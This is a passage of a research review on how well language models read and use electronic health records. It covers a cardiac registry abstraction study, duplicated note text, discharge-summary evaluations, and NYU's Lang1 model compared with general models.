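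Researchers have objected to exam scores for some time. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) compares relying on them to judging a driver by the written test alone. Wang (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed medical benchmarks and found that many are remote from clinical practice, do too little to keep test questions out of training data, and neglect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. BRIDGE is closer to clinical practice but does less to address confidence, since it scores a wrong answer the same however confident the model was.

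The summary of MedHELM, a benchmark from Stanford and its partners, is listed among Stanford Health Care's 2026 publications. It describes task categories that clinicians checked, so the choice of tasks starts from what clinicians do, whereas BRIDGE started from the datasets that were available. Wu, Gu and colleagues count 35 tasks in MedHELM, all in English, of which 12 use health records. MedHELM provides less evidence about clinical notes than BRIDGE does, but it also includes exam questions. Because the same models are tested on both, its results could provide the pairs of scores needed to calculate transfer.

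## Answering questions from a whole patient record: a cardiac registry study

A patient with a long illness can have hundreds of notes, and the answer to a question may be in one, in forty or split across several. BRIDGE and most of the other tests described so far supply a single text. Anyone working from the whole record also has to find the relevant notes, work out which statements are still true and choose between those that conflict. In an August 2026 study of unprocessed hospital records, language models answered 89.6% of a heart registry's questions correctly. Their accuracy on individual questions ranged from 12% to 100%.

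### Copied and scattered text

In the largest study of duplicated text, *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed 104 million notes about almost two million patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted text as duplicated if the same ten words in a row had already appeared in that patient's record. Of the 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicates. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020, during which time the hospitals also changed their inpatient record software. It approached 60% in the largest records. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier notes, and the rest from other people's.

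The method misses paraphrases, and it counts template wording that recurs from visit to visit, so it does not measure deliberate copying, which made up a much smaller share of the notes at Oregon. Either way, the reader has to get through the repeated text to find what is new. (Repetition also makes a passage easier to memorise for any model trained on the notes.)

Copying becomes dangerous when the facts change. Suppose a note from March lists the blood thinner warfarin, a cardiologist stops the drug in April, and three later notes reproduce the March list. Four notes then show warfarin as a current drug and only one correctly records that it was stopped, so relying on the majority of notes would give the wrong answer.

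A ban on copying would cause a different problem, because more of the important facts would remain only in old, short notes. Clinicians copy partly to keep those facts in a note that someone will read. Steinkamp and colleagues found that a note about a telephone call contained 42 new words on average, compared with 798 in an admission note, so a doctor would have to open about twelve telephone notes to read 500 new words.

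### How the registry study worked

A clinical registry collects the same facts about every patient who has a particular disease or procedure, for research and for comparing hospitals. For the American College of Cardiology's registries, trained staff called abstractors answer hundreds of questions per patient from the medical record. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this work. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the more complex questions and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 for the simpler ones. At each of two hospitals, two certified abstractors answered every question independently, then discussed their differences to agree on the reference answers.

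The pilot, at the first hospital, covered 168 questions about three patients in a registry of implanted heart devices. The model listed every document that might contain the answer to a question and indicated whether it could answer from each one. Questions about medical history and risk factors had an average of 89 candidate sources, compared with about 15 for demographic questions. The model marked only 42% of the history and risk factor sources as usable. The three patients averaged 157, 85 and 25 sources per history question, so the overall average could easily have been very different with another three patients. The pilot measured only whether the model indicated that it could answer, and Matheson and colleagues did not report how often those answers were right.

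The abstractors then used the pilot to choose which documents the model would receive for each group of questions. Questions about blood tests came with laboratory results, for example, and most questions about a patient's history came with a broad selection of notes. In the validation study, at the second hospital, the model received only these documents. The researchers asked 232 questions about 25 patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube to the heart, often to open a blocked artery. Some questions did not apply to every patient, which left 4,214 answers to score. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference or contained it.

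The two abstractors agreed on about 98% of the answers before discussing them, while the models' accuracy was 89.6%. Agreement and accuracy are different measures, but when two people disagree, one of them usually matches the final answer, so each abstractor probably matched it about 99% of the time. Because they also wrote the reference answers, they had an advantage that a third abstractor working separately would not have had, but it is unlikely to explain the nine-point gap between them and the models.

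Carta Healthcare ran the study and supplied the abstractors. Two of the four authors work for the company, and the other two, both at Stanford, advise it. Because Carta employs both abstractors and engineers, it is not obvious which result would have benefited the company.

### How easy questions raise the average

Before the validation study, the abstractors sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning they involved. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers each.

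| Category | Example | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | Did the patient receive this drug? | 62 | 96.1% |
| Presence of a condition | Does the patient have diabetes? | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative | What is the patient's date of birth? | 18 | 93.7% |
| Measurement | What was the haemoglobin level? | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | Why did the patient need the procedure? | 22 | 76.6% |
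| Event timing | When did the patient arrive? | 4 | 62.0% |

The four easier categories contain 131 questions, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. The two harder ones contain 26, with an average of 74.4%. Because there are five times as many easy questions, the overall average is close to the easy score:

(131 × 94.9 + 26 × 74.4) ÷ 157 = 91.5

If the registry had asked equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the same models with the same abilities would have averaged about 85%.

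Rare questions have a similar effect. When Matheson and colleagues weighted all 232 questions equally, accuracy was 84.0%, which implies an average of only about 68% on the 75 questions with fewer than 20 answers. These questions barely affect the headline figure of 89.6%, which weights every answer equally, so a question that applies to three patients counts only three times. Each of these questions has too few answers for its own score to be reliable, but together the scores suggest that the models did worse on less common situations.

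The difference between easy and hard questions may also be larger than the table shows. The stronger model handled the more complex questions, so a single model would probably have shown a larger drop in accuracy. Some questions did not fit the pattern. The models recorded diabetes and high blood pressure perfectly but were right only 68% of the time about a previous heart attack, which a patient may report without tests confirming it. They also got one of the name questions right only 48% of the time, although it required no medical judgement.

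The lowest score was 12%, on the reason for the visit to the catheterisation laboratory. An abstractor has to combine the symptoms, the heart tracing, a series of blood tests and the doctors' account to choose among the registry's options. The answer may not appear in the registry's terms in any single document.

### When did the patient arrive?

The models gave the right arrival time for 5 of the 25 patients. The invented entries below show how three documents can disagree without any of them being wrong.

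| Document | Entry | What happened then |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance handoff | 3 March, "arr 23:52" | The ambulance reached the hospital. |
| Triage note | 4 March, "arrived 00:04 via EMS" | A nurse first assessed the patient. |
| Nursing intake | 4 March, "pt arrived 00:31" | The patient reached the cardiac unit. |

If the registry records when the patient reached the hospital, the correct entry is 23:52 on 3 March. The triage time is only twelve minutes later, but it falls on 4 March, so using it would also give the wrong date. Later notes may repeat "presented on 4 March", which makes the wrong date look well supported. An abstractor resolves this by recognising that "arrived" refers to three different places and putting the events in order. If the triage note had instead given 23:45, before the ambulance came, the order would make no sense, and the abstractor would need a rule about which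 clock to trust.

Hospitals use arrival times to measure how long people with heart attacks wait for treatment, so a difference of twelve minutes can matter, though it would not for many research purposes.

The low score for event timing is based on four questions. The models gave the correct arrival time for 5 of the 25 patients (20%), the correct discharge time for 15, the correct end time of the procedure for 20 and its correct start time for 22. With so few patients, the true rate for arrival could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 39%. Even so, the models did much worse on arrival times than on procedure times, which would make sense if staff record a procedure's start and end in one place as it happens.

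The study's design may also have made timing look harder than it is. The models received the patient's entire record for questions about arrival, discharge and procedure start, but only selected documents for most other questions. The amount of text may have caused some of the errors. Length alone does not explain them, since the models did well on procedure start with the same full record.

### Whether experts disagree too

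Matheson and colleagues think it unlikely that hard questions are hard because experts disagree about the answers, as some researchers believe. Such disagreement would mean that low scores partly reflect unreliable reference answers. But if it explained an accuracy of 12% to 20%, they argue, the abstractors should have disagreed nearly as often as answers were marked wrong, and they agreed 98% of the time. However, the study did not record agreement for each category, and Matheson and colleagues acknowledge that the many easy questions raise the abstractors' average too.

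At 98% agreement, the abstractors would have disagreed on about 84 of the 4,214 answers. The model got 42 of 50 answers wrong on the two hardest questions, which asked about the reason for the visit and the arrival time. The abstractors could have disagreed about all 50 and still reached 98% overall, so the argument fails for those two questions.

Expert disagreement is a more plausible explanation for the failures on the hard questions as a group. The 26 questions about interpretation and timing had 629 answers, and the model failed to give the right one 163 times. Even if all 84 disagreements had occurred on these questions, they could account for only about half of the failures. In the other half, two people working separately had reached the same answer and the model had not. Expert disagreement may therefore explain some of the low scores, but not most of the gap between the models and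 the abstractors.

A study of single reports provides a clearer case because it measured human agreement for each item. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), the best models' overall scores were close to the agreement between human raters, and slightly above it for Dutch melanoma reports. But the model scored 0.48 on the reason for requesting a pathology examination of a soft-tissue tumour, where the human raters' agreement was 0.83, so people can evidently agree on a matter of interpretation that a model gets wrong.

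Open-ended questions are more ambiguous than registry questions, which come with written definitions. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient and looked for other ways to interpret them. For 87 of the questions, physicians accepted at least one alternative interpretation with a different answer. A question about a patient's "recent" scans could mean those from the past month or the past year. Scoring each response against the interpretation that suited it best raised the average share of expected facts by 12 percentage points. A test with only one accepted answer clearly penalises some reasonable responses, although picking the best of several scores will always raise the average somewhat.

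### Wrong answers instead of no answer

Matheson and colleagues told the model to answer only when confident. It declined 43 times (about 1%) and gave wrong answers about 9% of the time. Even on timing questions, it declined only 4.9% of the time. On the six questions with the lowest accuracy, the detailed results imply that it gave 63 right answers and 86 wrong ones, and declined once.

When asked about planned bypass surgery, the model declined to answer for 6 of 24 patients and was wrong about only one. A person checking the results would know to look up those six, but couldn't tell from the answers alone which arrival times were wrong.

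Matheson and colleagues suggest that models guess because their training gives credit for a right answer and none for saying they don't know. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, and models do not behave this way on every task. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026), a study of cancer records at the University of North Carolina, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models from OpenAI sometimes returned no value and explained that the notes contained too little information. When these models could not establish an exact date, they typically gave the month or the year. Two smaller models, Gemma 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, were more likely to guess. The scoring treated a missing value as an error, which lowered the scores of the more cautious models.

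A hospital can also decide in advance which questions to leave to people. If abstractors had answered the 26 interpretation and timing questions, they would have done about 15% of the work and prevented 163 of the roughly 440 failures. The models' accuracy on the remaining questions would still have been only about 92%, partly because of the rare ones.

### Other tests on full records

Fuchs and colleagues provide the best check on the registry study, because they worked at a university and included 5,939 patients with seven kinds of cancer. Dates were again the hardest items. The best models gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment about 55% of the time, and a date within 30 days about 85% of the time. For items such as the cancer's stage and which side of the body it was on, the best F1 scores were around 0.8. The researchers made the task easier by supplying only five types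 of report, from a period around the diagnosis date already in the registry, which a hospital would not have for a new patient.

Two companies that supply cancer data have reported results closer to human performance, each in a test of its own system. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Clinical Abstraction of Electronic Health Records*, Manghnani, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested Tempus's system on the records of 222 people with lung cancer, which averaged 248 pages. The system first gave GPT-4o the 16 most relevant documents, then passed the whole record to Gemini 1.5 Pro if those seemed insufficient. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with two abstractors was between 0.96 and 1 for demographic facts and between 0.81 and 0.86 for the first treatment and its start date. Dates within 30 days of each other counted as agreement.

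The system also supplied values that both abstractors had left blank, including 38.5% of such items for tumour markers. Often it had found a real test result from Tempus when the rules asked only for results from other laboratories, so it had misunderstood the rules rather than the record. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), users of an abstraction tool likewise found that a model could produce answers of human quality if the written instructions were good enough. Experienced abstractors know many unwritten conventions.

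In *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events*, Cohen, Krismer and Magee (2025) at Flatiron Health used models to identify whether and when patients' cancer had worsened, across 14 kinds of cancer. The models performed almost as well as expert abstractors, and their data gave nearly identical estimates of how long patients lived without their cancer worsening. This is good evidence that models can support research on groups of patients, but weaker evidence that they are accurate for any one patient, because dates that are too early and too late can cancel out in an average.

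Some apparent model errors are human errors. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports that a model's entries matched routine radiotherapy data 83.8% of the time, but reviewers found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong. Studies that compare a model with data entered by one person can therefore underestimate the model. Matheson and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using two people.

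Cahoon and colleagues tested newer models on longer records, with a median of 400 notes per patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the questions and reference answers from de-identified Stanford notes, and physicians checked them. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, finding 78% of the expected facts. The models rarely made things up, and the record supported 99.2% of the facts in a sample of responses. Their errors were mostly omissions. For example, when asked about a patient's pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported episodes in December 2020 and May 2022 but omitted two more recent admissions, in June and August 2022, when a blood test for the disease was normal. A doctor reading that answer might be too quick to suspect pancreatitis again.

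When models received as many recent notes as would fit, the share of facts they found was about 12 percentage points lower on average for questions that required facts from several visits than for other questions. Searching the record first and giving the models only the passages closest in meaning to the question let them find as many facts overall with 69% less text, but the drop for questions about several visits was about the same. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 contradicted itself about whether a bone marrow biopsy existed when given the recent notes, and the search retrieved the biopsy report.

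### Summaries of real hospital stays

A summary has no fixed list of questions, so the model must also decide what matters. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had the 2023 version of GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Only 33 of the summaries were free of errors, while 47 omitted something relevant and 42 contained invented information. These results are old, and each summary was based on a single note. The study also used software to remove text from the notes to protect privacy, which caused some of the inventions. Of the 48 that reviewers described, 15 filled the resulting gaps. In the most serious of these, the model wrote that the patient had a probable stroke when the patient had a migraine.

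Doctors also write imperfect summaries. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), junior doctors at New York University edited summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written them. They changed 31.5% of the text in the models' drafts and 44.8% in the physicians'. Senior doctors rated the models' edited summaries as more complete than the physicians' but slightly more prone to false statements, some of them about the order of events. The older GPT models in this tool could not process a whole stay at once, so they worked from summaries of summaries, which often confused the order of events. Newer models can take in more text and do not need this workaround. Some of the researchers worked for Epic, which makes the tool.

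*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* evaluated GPT-4o at a Dutch hospital in 292 blinded comparisons. The AI summaries were shorter than the physicians' and matched their total quality score, but were less complete. Despite the matching total scores, both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries, compared with 95.5% of the physicians'.

Newer models still often omit information, although not in every setting. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared models' and physicians' ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1 made an average of 2.31 errors per record, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 2.56 and physicians made 1.38. The models omitted more than twice as much as the physicians but did not invent more. In newborn intensive care, *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* found that a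 model's summaries scored higher than clinicians' on every measure, with the largest advantage in completeness. That test used a list of up to 72 specific items, which may suit a model better than an open request to include whatever matters.

Hospitals are already using such tools on whole records. At Duke, a system called Scout answers clinicians' questions about a patient and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) studied how staff used Scout but did not retest its accuracy. Links do little to reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no link to check. They make false claims easier to catch if they lead to the right passage. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tested 24 models on series of questions about patients' discharge summaries and found them worse at identifying the supporting evidence than at giving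 the answer. Their errors also accumulated from one question to the next, and good scores on single questions did not reliably predict good scores on a series.

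## Training a model on a hospital's own notes: NYU's Lang1

The models in the registry study had general training and worked from instructions, but a hospital can also train a model on its own notes. Researchers disagree about whether this is worthwhile. Some think a model must learn from clinical notes to handle them well, because the public web contains hardly any. Others expect general models to catch up as they get larger, soon making a specialised model out of date.

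The largest experiment on the first side comes from New York University, where Jiang, Chen and colleagues built a family of models called Lang1 from hospital notes and web text. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter version predicted hospital outcomes better than fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size. Most of its ability came from the fine-tuning, though, and predicting an outcome is a different skill from reading a note.

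### How NYU built and tested it

Lang1 comes in three sizes, with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The university's hospital group, NYU Langone Health, supplied 180 million notes about 11.7 million patients from 2003 to 2023, including pathology and radiology reports. These came to about 80 billion tokens, and the researchers added 627 billion tokens of web text. They drew equally on the two sources during pretraining, so the notes made up half of the training text but only about 11% of the collection. Training the 1-billion-parameter model covered the notes about twice and only a quarter of the web text. It took about 30 days on 64 specialised chips, which would cost roughly $180,000 to rent.

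The researchers also built a test, ReMedE, from 668,331 notes. Each item gives the model one note and a multiple-choice question. The right answers come from the hospital's records, so nobody had to label notes by hand.

| Task | Type of note | Question | Most relevant share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Discharge | Will the patient be back within 30 days? | 11.3% yes |
| Death | Admission | Will the patient die during this stay? | 1.8% yes |
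| Length of stay | Admission | 0–2 days, 3, 4–5 or more? | 45.6% stayed 0–2 days |
| Comorbidity coding | Admission | How high is the patient's Charlson index, a score for chronic illness? | 68.4% scored 0 |
| Insurance denial | Admission | Will the insurer reject the claim, at least at first? | 13.9% yes |

The main results come from 2024 notes, which are later than any the models trained on. This imitates real use, where a model trained on past patients is used on future ones. It also makes the test harder, since Lang1 and NYUTron, an earlier NYU model, both did worse at predicting readmission the further the test notes were from the training period.

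### Reading an AUROC score

Jiang and colleagues scored every task by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives five patients these risks of readmission.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Came back? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 0.40 | No |
| C | 0.30 | Yes |
| D | 0.20 | No |
| E | 0.10 | No |

There are six ways to pair a patient who came back with one who did not. The model ranks A above B, D and E, and C above D and E, but it wrongly ranks C below B. It gets five of the six pairs right, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a score below 0.5 means the model tends to rank patients who came back below those who did not.

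AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If the model halved every risk estimate, its AUROC would stay the same, although the estimates would now be far too low. A model with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when the outcome is rare. Suppose 180 of 10,000 patients die, and a model flags 90% of those who die and 10% of those who survive, which is about what an AUROC of 0.96 allows. The model flags 162 patients who die and 982 who survive, so only one in seven flagged patients dies.

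### The results

Without fine-tuning, the best model scored 0.942 at predicting death. On the other four tasks, scores ranged from 0.366 to 0.717. The general models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, none newer than early 2025. Lang1 also did badly. The table compares it with a general model of about the same size, before and after each was fine-tuned on the task.

| Task | Lang1 1B before | Llama 3.2 1B before | Lang1 1B after | Llama 3.2 1B after |
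|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Death | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Length of stay | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Comorbidity coding | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Insurance denial | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Jiang and colleagues report that the fine-tuned Lang1 1B beat the fine-tuned general models by 3.64 to 6.75 points, where a point is 0.01 of AUROC. It beat the best model without fine-tuning by 1.66 points in predicting death and 23.66 in predicting insurance denial. The task-by-task figures above, from elsewhere in the paper, don't quite match the 3.64 to 6.75 range, because Lang1's lead over Llama 3.2 1B is only about one point for death and two for comorbidity and insurance denial. A 2026 revision of *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* keeps the main conclusions.

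The comparison with larger models was uneven. The model 70 times Lang1's size was a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It was too big for the researchers to fine-tune fully on one machine, so they froze it and trained a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA. They adjusted all of Lang1's own parameters. For fine-tuning, they also cut every note to its first 512 tokens, although the notes average about 1,000 words, so larger models could not benefit from their ability to handle long texts.

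GPT-4o was also handicapped, because the researchers could not see its probabilities and had to estimate them by asking each question ten times and counting the answers. This allows only eleven risk levels and produces many ties, which can lower an AUROC. For comorbidity, they used a single answer. These choices were practical, but they make the result weak evidence that model size doesn't help.

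### Three possible causes

Lang1's scores could come from its clinical pretraining, from fine-tuning on the task, or from knowledge of how one hospital group works. Comparing a fine-tuned Lang1 with an untuned GPT-4o can't separate these effects.

Fine-tuning clearly mattered most. Lang1 was no better than Llama before fine-tuning, which raised its readmission score by 29 points. As pretraining went on, Lang1 improved at answering questions about science passages and journal abstracts, but its predictions about patients stayed close to guessing. The paper suggests that learning to predict the next word does not teach a model which patients will come back, and that it needs examples with known outcomes. This is more convincing than the explanation Jiang conjectured in an August 2025 talk on the project, that general models fail at these tasks because the web lacks the specialised knowledge.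 That can't be the whole explanation, because Lang1 was trained on 80 billion tokens of notes and still failed before fine-tuning.

Clinical pretraining had a smaller effect. Jiang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on labelled discharge notes with no pretraining. It scored 7 points below the fully pretrained version on readmission, or about 0.70. Llama, pretrained on 9 trillion tokens of mostly general text, reached 0.72, and Lang1 reached 0.77. Very roughly, general pretraining added two points and the notes another five. This is only a rough estimate because Llama also differs from Lang1 in design, and the researchers did not train a Lang1 on web text alone.

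Clinical pretraining helped most when labelled examples were scarce. NYU had 362,259 labelled discharge notes for training, which few hospitals could match. A smaller hospital, or one interested in a rare disease, might therefore gain more from a model like Lang1 if it could obtain one.

The effect of local knowledge is hard to isolate at NYU because the training and test notes come from the same hospitals. A model could learn the standard wording of NYU's templates, or which treatments local insurers tend to reject. Such knowledge is most likely to help in predicting insurance denials. Fine-tuning Lang1 to predict denials raised its score on that task from 0.43 to 0.87, but barely helped it predict readmission (0.50) and made its predictions of death worse than guessing (0.30).

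### Transfer to other hospitals

Testing a model at another hospital removes much of the benefit of local knowledge. Jiang and colleagues ran such a test with Boston records from MIMIC-III, fine-tuning each model on either NYU or Boston notes. All scores below are for Boston patients.

| Task | Notes used for fine-tuning | Lang1 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | NYU | 0.664 | 0.608 |
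| Readmission | Boston | 0.677 | 0.583 |
| Death | NYU | 0.837 | 0.831 |
| Death | Boston | 0.855 | 0.773 |
| Length of stay | NYU | 0.652 | 0.616 |
| Length of stay | Boston | 0.648 | 0.552 |

Lang1 did about as well in Boston when fine-tuned on NYU's examples as when fine-tuned on Boston's own, so what it learned from fine-tuning was not specific to New York. It also scored higher than Llama in all six comparisons, although its lead in predicting death with NYU's examples was only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. Lang1 apparently learned something about notes in general from clinical pretraining. Its lead was larger with the Boston examples, which are far fewer. This again fits the idea that clinical pretraining helps most when labels are scarce.

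Both models scored lower in Boston than in New York. Lang1's readmission score fell from 0.77 to about 0.67. The Boston data, MIMIC-III, covers intensive care patients, whose outcomes may be harder to predict, so we can't conclude that the language of the notes caused the lower scores.

In an earlier study, *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested ClinicLLM at four New York hospitals in one hospital group. The model has 109 million parameters and learned only from about 4.1 billion words of the group's notes. The researchers fine-tuned it to predict readmission from admission notes, then compared its accuracy between hospitals and kinds of patient. It was less accurate at the hospitals with fewer training examples, and for patients who were elderly, had several chronic illnesses or had government insurance.

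The researchers tried three remedies. The first fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each hospital's own notes. The second added similar notes from other hospitals to the training data for the two smallest hospitals. The third sorted patients into four clusters and trained a copy for each. Fine-tuning on each hospital's own notes worked best, improving the AUROC by 0.25% to 11.74%, with the largest gains where data was limited.

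This was a fairly easy test of transfer, because ClinicLLM's pretraining already included notes from all four hospitals, with 60% of them from one. The study also doesn't show how much of the variation came from the way staff write, since accuracy was associated with age and illness as well as the length of the notes. In NYU Langone Health's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System*, Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon who worked on both projects, attributes a similar drop in NYUTron's accuracy between a Manhattan hospital and one in Brooklyn to differences in their patient populations, and says local fine-tuning made up the loss.

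### What a readmission prediction shows about reading

A model can understand a discharge note and still predict readmission poorly, because readmission depends partly on what happens later at home, such as a fall or a missed prescription. According to NYU Langone Health, NYUTron predicted readmissions better than six physicians did. Physicians can read notes well, so their lower accuracy must have a cause other than misreading them.

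A good prediction doesn't prove that a model understood the note. For example, an invented note might read, "4th adm this yr, ESRD on HD, lives alone, denies CP." The patient is on her fourth admission this year, has end-stage kidney disease, depends on dialysis, lives alone and says she has no chest pain. A model could rate her as high risk from the words "ESRD" and "4th" without working out that "denies" applies to the chest pain. Its prediction might even look a little better if it misread the note as saying that she has chest pain.

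*Resource-Conscious Modeling for Next-Day Discharge Prediction Using Clinical Notes* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 ways of predicting from notes whether a spine surgery patient at the University of California, Irvine, would go home the next day. The best was a conventional program that uses weighted word counts, with an AUROC of 0.80. It beat fine-tuned small language models, including one pretrained on clinical text. Word counts don't capture sentence structure, so much of the useful signal must lie in which words occur.

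In November 2026, the same group examined which words a model relied on to predict discharge (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*). They fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a small model with clinical pretraining, on 1,956 spine surgery stays and used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. Words such as "discharge" and "dc" were among the most influential, even though the researchers had removed notes written too close to the patient's departure. If a surgeon's note says "likely home tomorrow", the model can make its prediction by repeating the surgeon's plan.

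The researchers masked these words in the training notes and trained the model again. Its predictions became more cautious and its probabilities matched the real rates better, but its AUROC did not consistently improve. Some of the masked words were legitimate evidence, since a colleague would also take note of a discharge plan. A stronger reason for caution is that models using no notes, just data such as procedure codes and age, reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95.

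Adding notes to structured data seems to improve readmission predictions slightly. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) cites a system that scored 0.704 from structured data and 0.727 when it also used discharge summaries and the titles of diagnoses and procedures. Lang1's main comparison includes only language models, so it does not show how much of the 0.77 a simpler program could have reached from age, diagnoses and past admissions.

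Lang1's results across tasks also suggest that it learned a general sense of how ill a patient is. Fine-tuning on readmission alone raised its score on the death task from 0.56 to 0.84 and on the comorbidity task from 0.54 to 0.77. Fine-tuning on length of stay did not improve its score on the death task (0.47). The team's doctors explained that patients who die tend to do so either quickly or after a long stay, so a long stay alone is a poor predictor of death.

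Comorbidity coding is the ReMedE task most like reading comprehension, because an admission note usually lists the patient's chronic illnesses. Llama came within two points of Lang1 on it, which gives little support to the claim that a model needs clinical pretraining to understand notes. However, the correct answers came from billing codes, which may not always match the text.

### The debate since 2023

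An older study, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) by Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues, gives better evidence about reading. It compared 12 models on three tasks made from MIMIC records. One was MedNLI, the inference test that BRIDGE also uses. In RadQA, the model has to find the answer to a doctor's question in a radiology report, and in CLIP it has to pick out the sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up. The table shows some of the models.

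| Model | Parameters | Main pretraining text | MedNLI (accuracy) | RadQA (F1) | CLIP (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | Journals and notes | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.707 |
| GatorTron | 345 million | Notes | 0.883 | 0.759 | 0.690 |
| RoBERTa | 345 million | General | 0.852 | 0.684 | 0.677 |
| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | Notes | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | General | 0.849 | 0.700 | 0.629 |
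| PubMedGPT | 2.7 billion | Journals | 0.870 | 0.698 | 0.666 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | General | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.640 |
| GPT-3, prompted only | 175 billion | Undisclosed | 0.805 | 0.619 | 0.146 |

Comparing the two T5-Large models tests the effect of clinical pretraining more cleanly than Lang1 does, because they have the same design and size and both were fine-tuned on each task. The clinical model scored 2.3 to 4.5 points higher than the general one and roughly matched a general model four times as large. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity with one hospital, since the clinical model was trained on MIMIC notes and the tests also came from MIMIC.

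PubMedGPT scored about ten points higher than GatorTron on the American medical licensing exam but did worse on most measures here. By the formula used earlier for BRIDGE, its exam lead transferred at about −0.1 to MedNLI and −0.6 to RadQA. A hospital choosing between the two models by exam score would have picked the worse one for reading radiology reports.

GPT-3's poor results are now weak evidence against general models. It had only instructions and examples in its prompt, and it struggled with CLIP partly because the categories were vague. On MedNLI it scored 9.5 points below the best clinical model, which scored 90.0%. Two years later, Wu, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same kind of question without fine-tuning or examples, and it scored 87.4%, closing most of the gap.

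Most of the evidence against specialised medical training comes from models trained differently from Lang1. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits one may handicap another. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. After fine-tuning, the medical models had a small average advantage of 1.6 points on exam-style questions and no significant overall advantage on notes.

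An earlier version of that work, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), tested seven of these models on exam-style questions. The medical models won 12.1% of those comparisons and lost 38.2%. The training texts that the developers have disclosed are mainly journal articles, guidelines and exam questions, and include no hospital notes. These studies are therefore good evidence that more medical literature does little for a strong general model, but they don't show what effect hospital notes would have.

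The same limit applies to most later results. On BRIDGE, most medically tuned models did worse than general ones, in part because they had been trained on literature and built on older models. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) found that small general models tended to beat medical ones, particularly at answering questions. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues' *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (December 2025) appeared two weeks after the Lang1 paper and shares several authors with it. The two papers have almost opposite titles, but they are compatible because the later one compares commercial assistants and general models on benchmark questions, while the Lang1 paper concerns predictions from one hospital group's notes.

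| Study | Medical text used in training | Tasks | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues, 2023 | Mainly notes | Reading short passages from notes and reports | Small clinical models |
| Jeong and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly journals, guidelines and exams | Exam questions and questions about notes | Mostly general models, or neither |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2025 | NYU notes | Predicting outcomes, costs and illness scores | Lang1, after fine-tuning |
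| Vishwanath and colleagues, 2025 | Varies by product | Medical benchmarks | General models |

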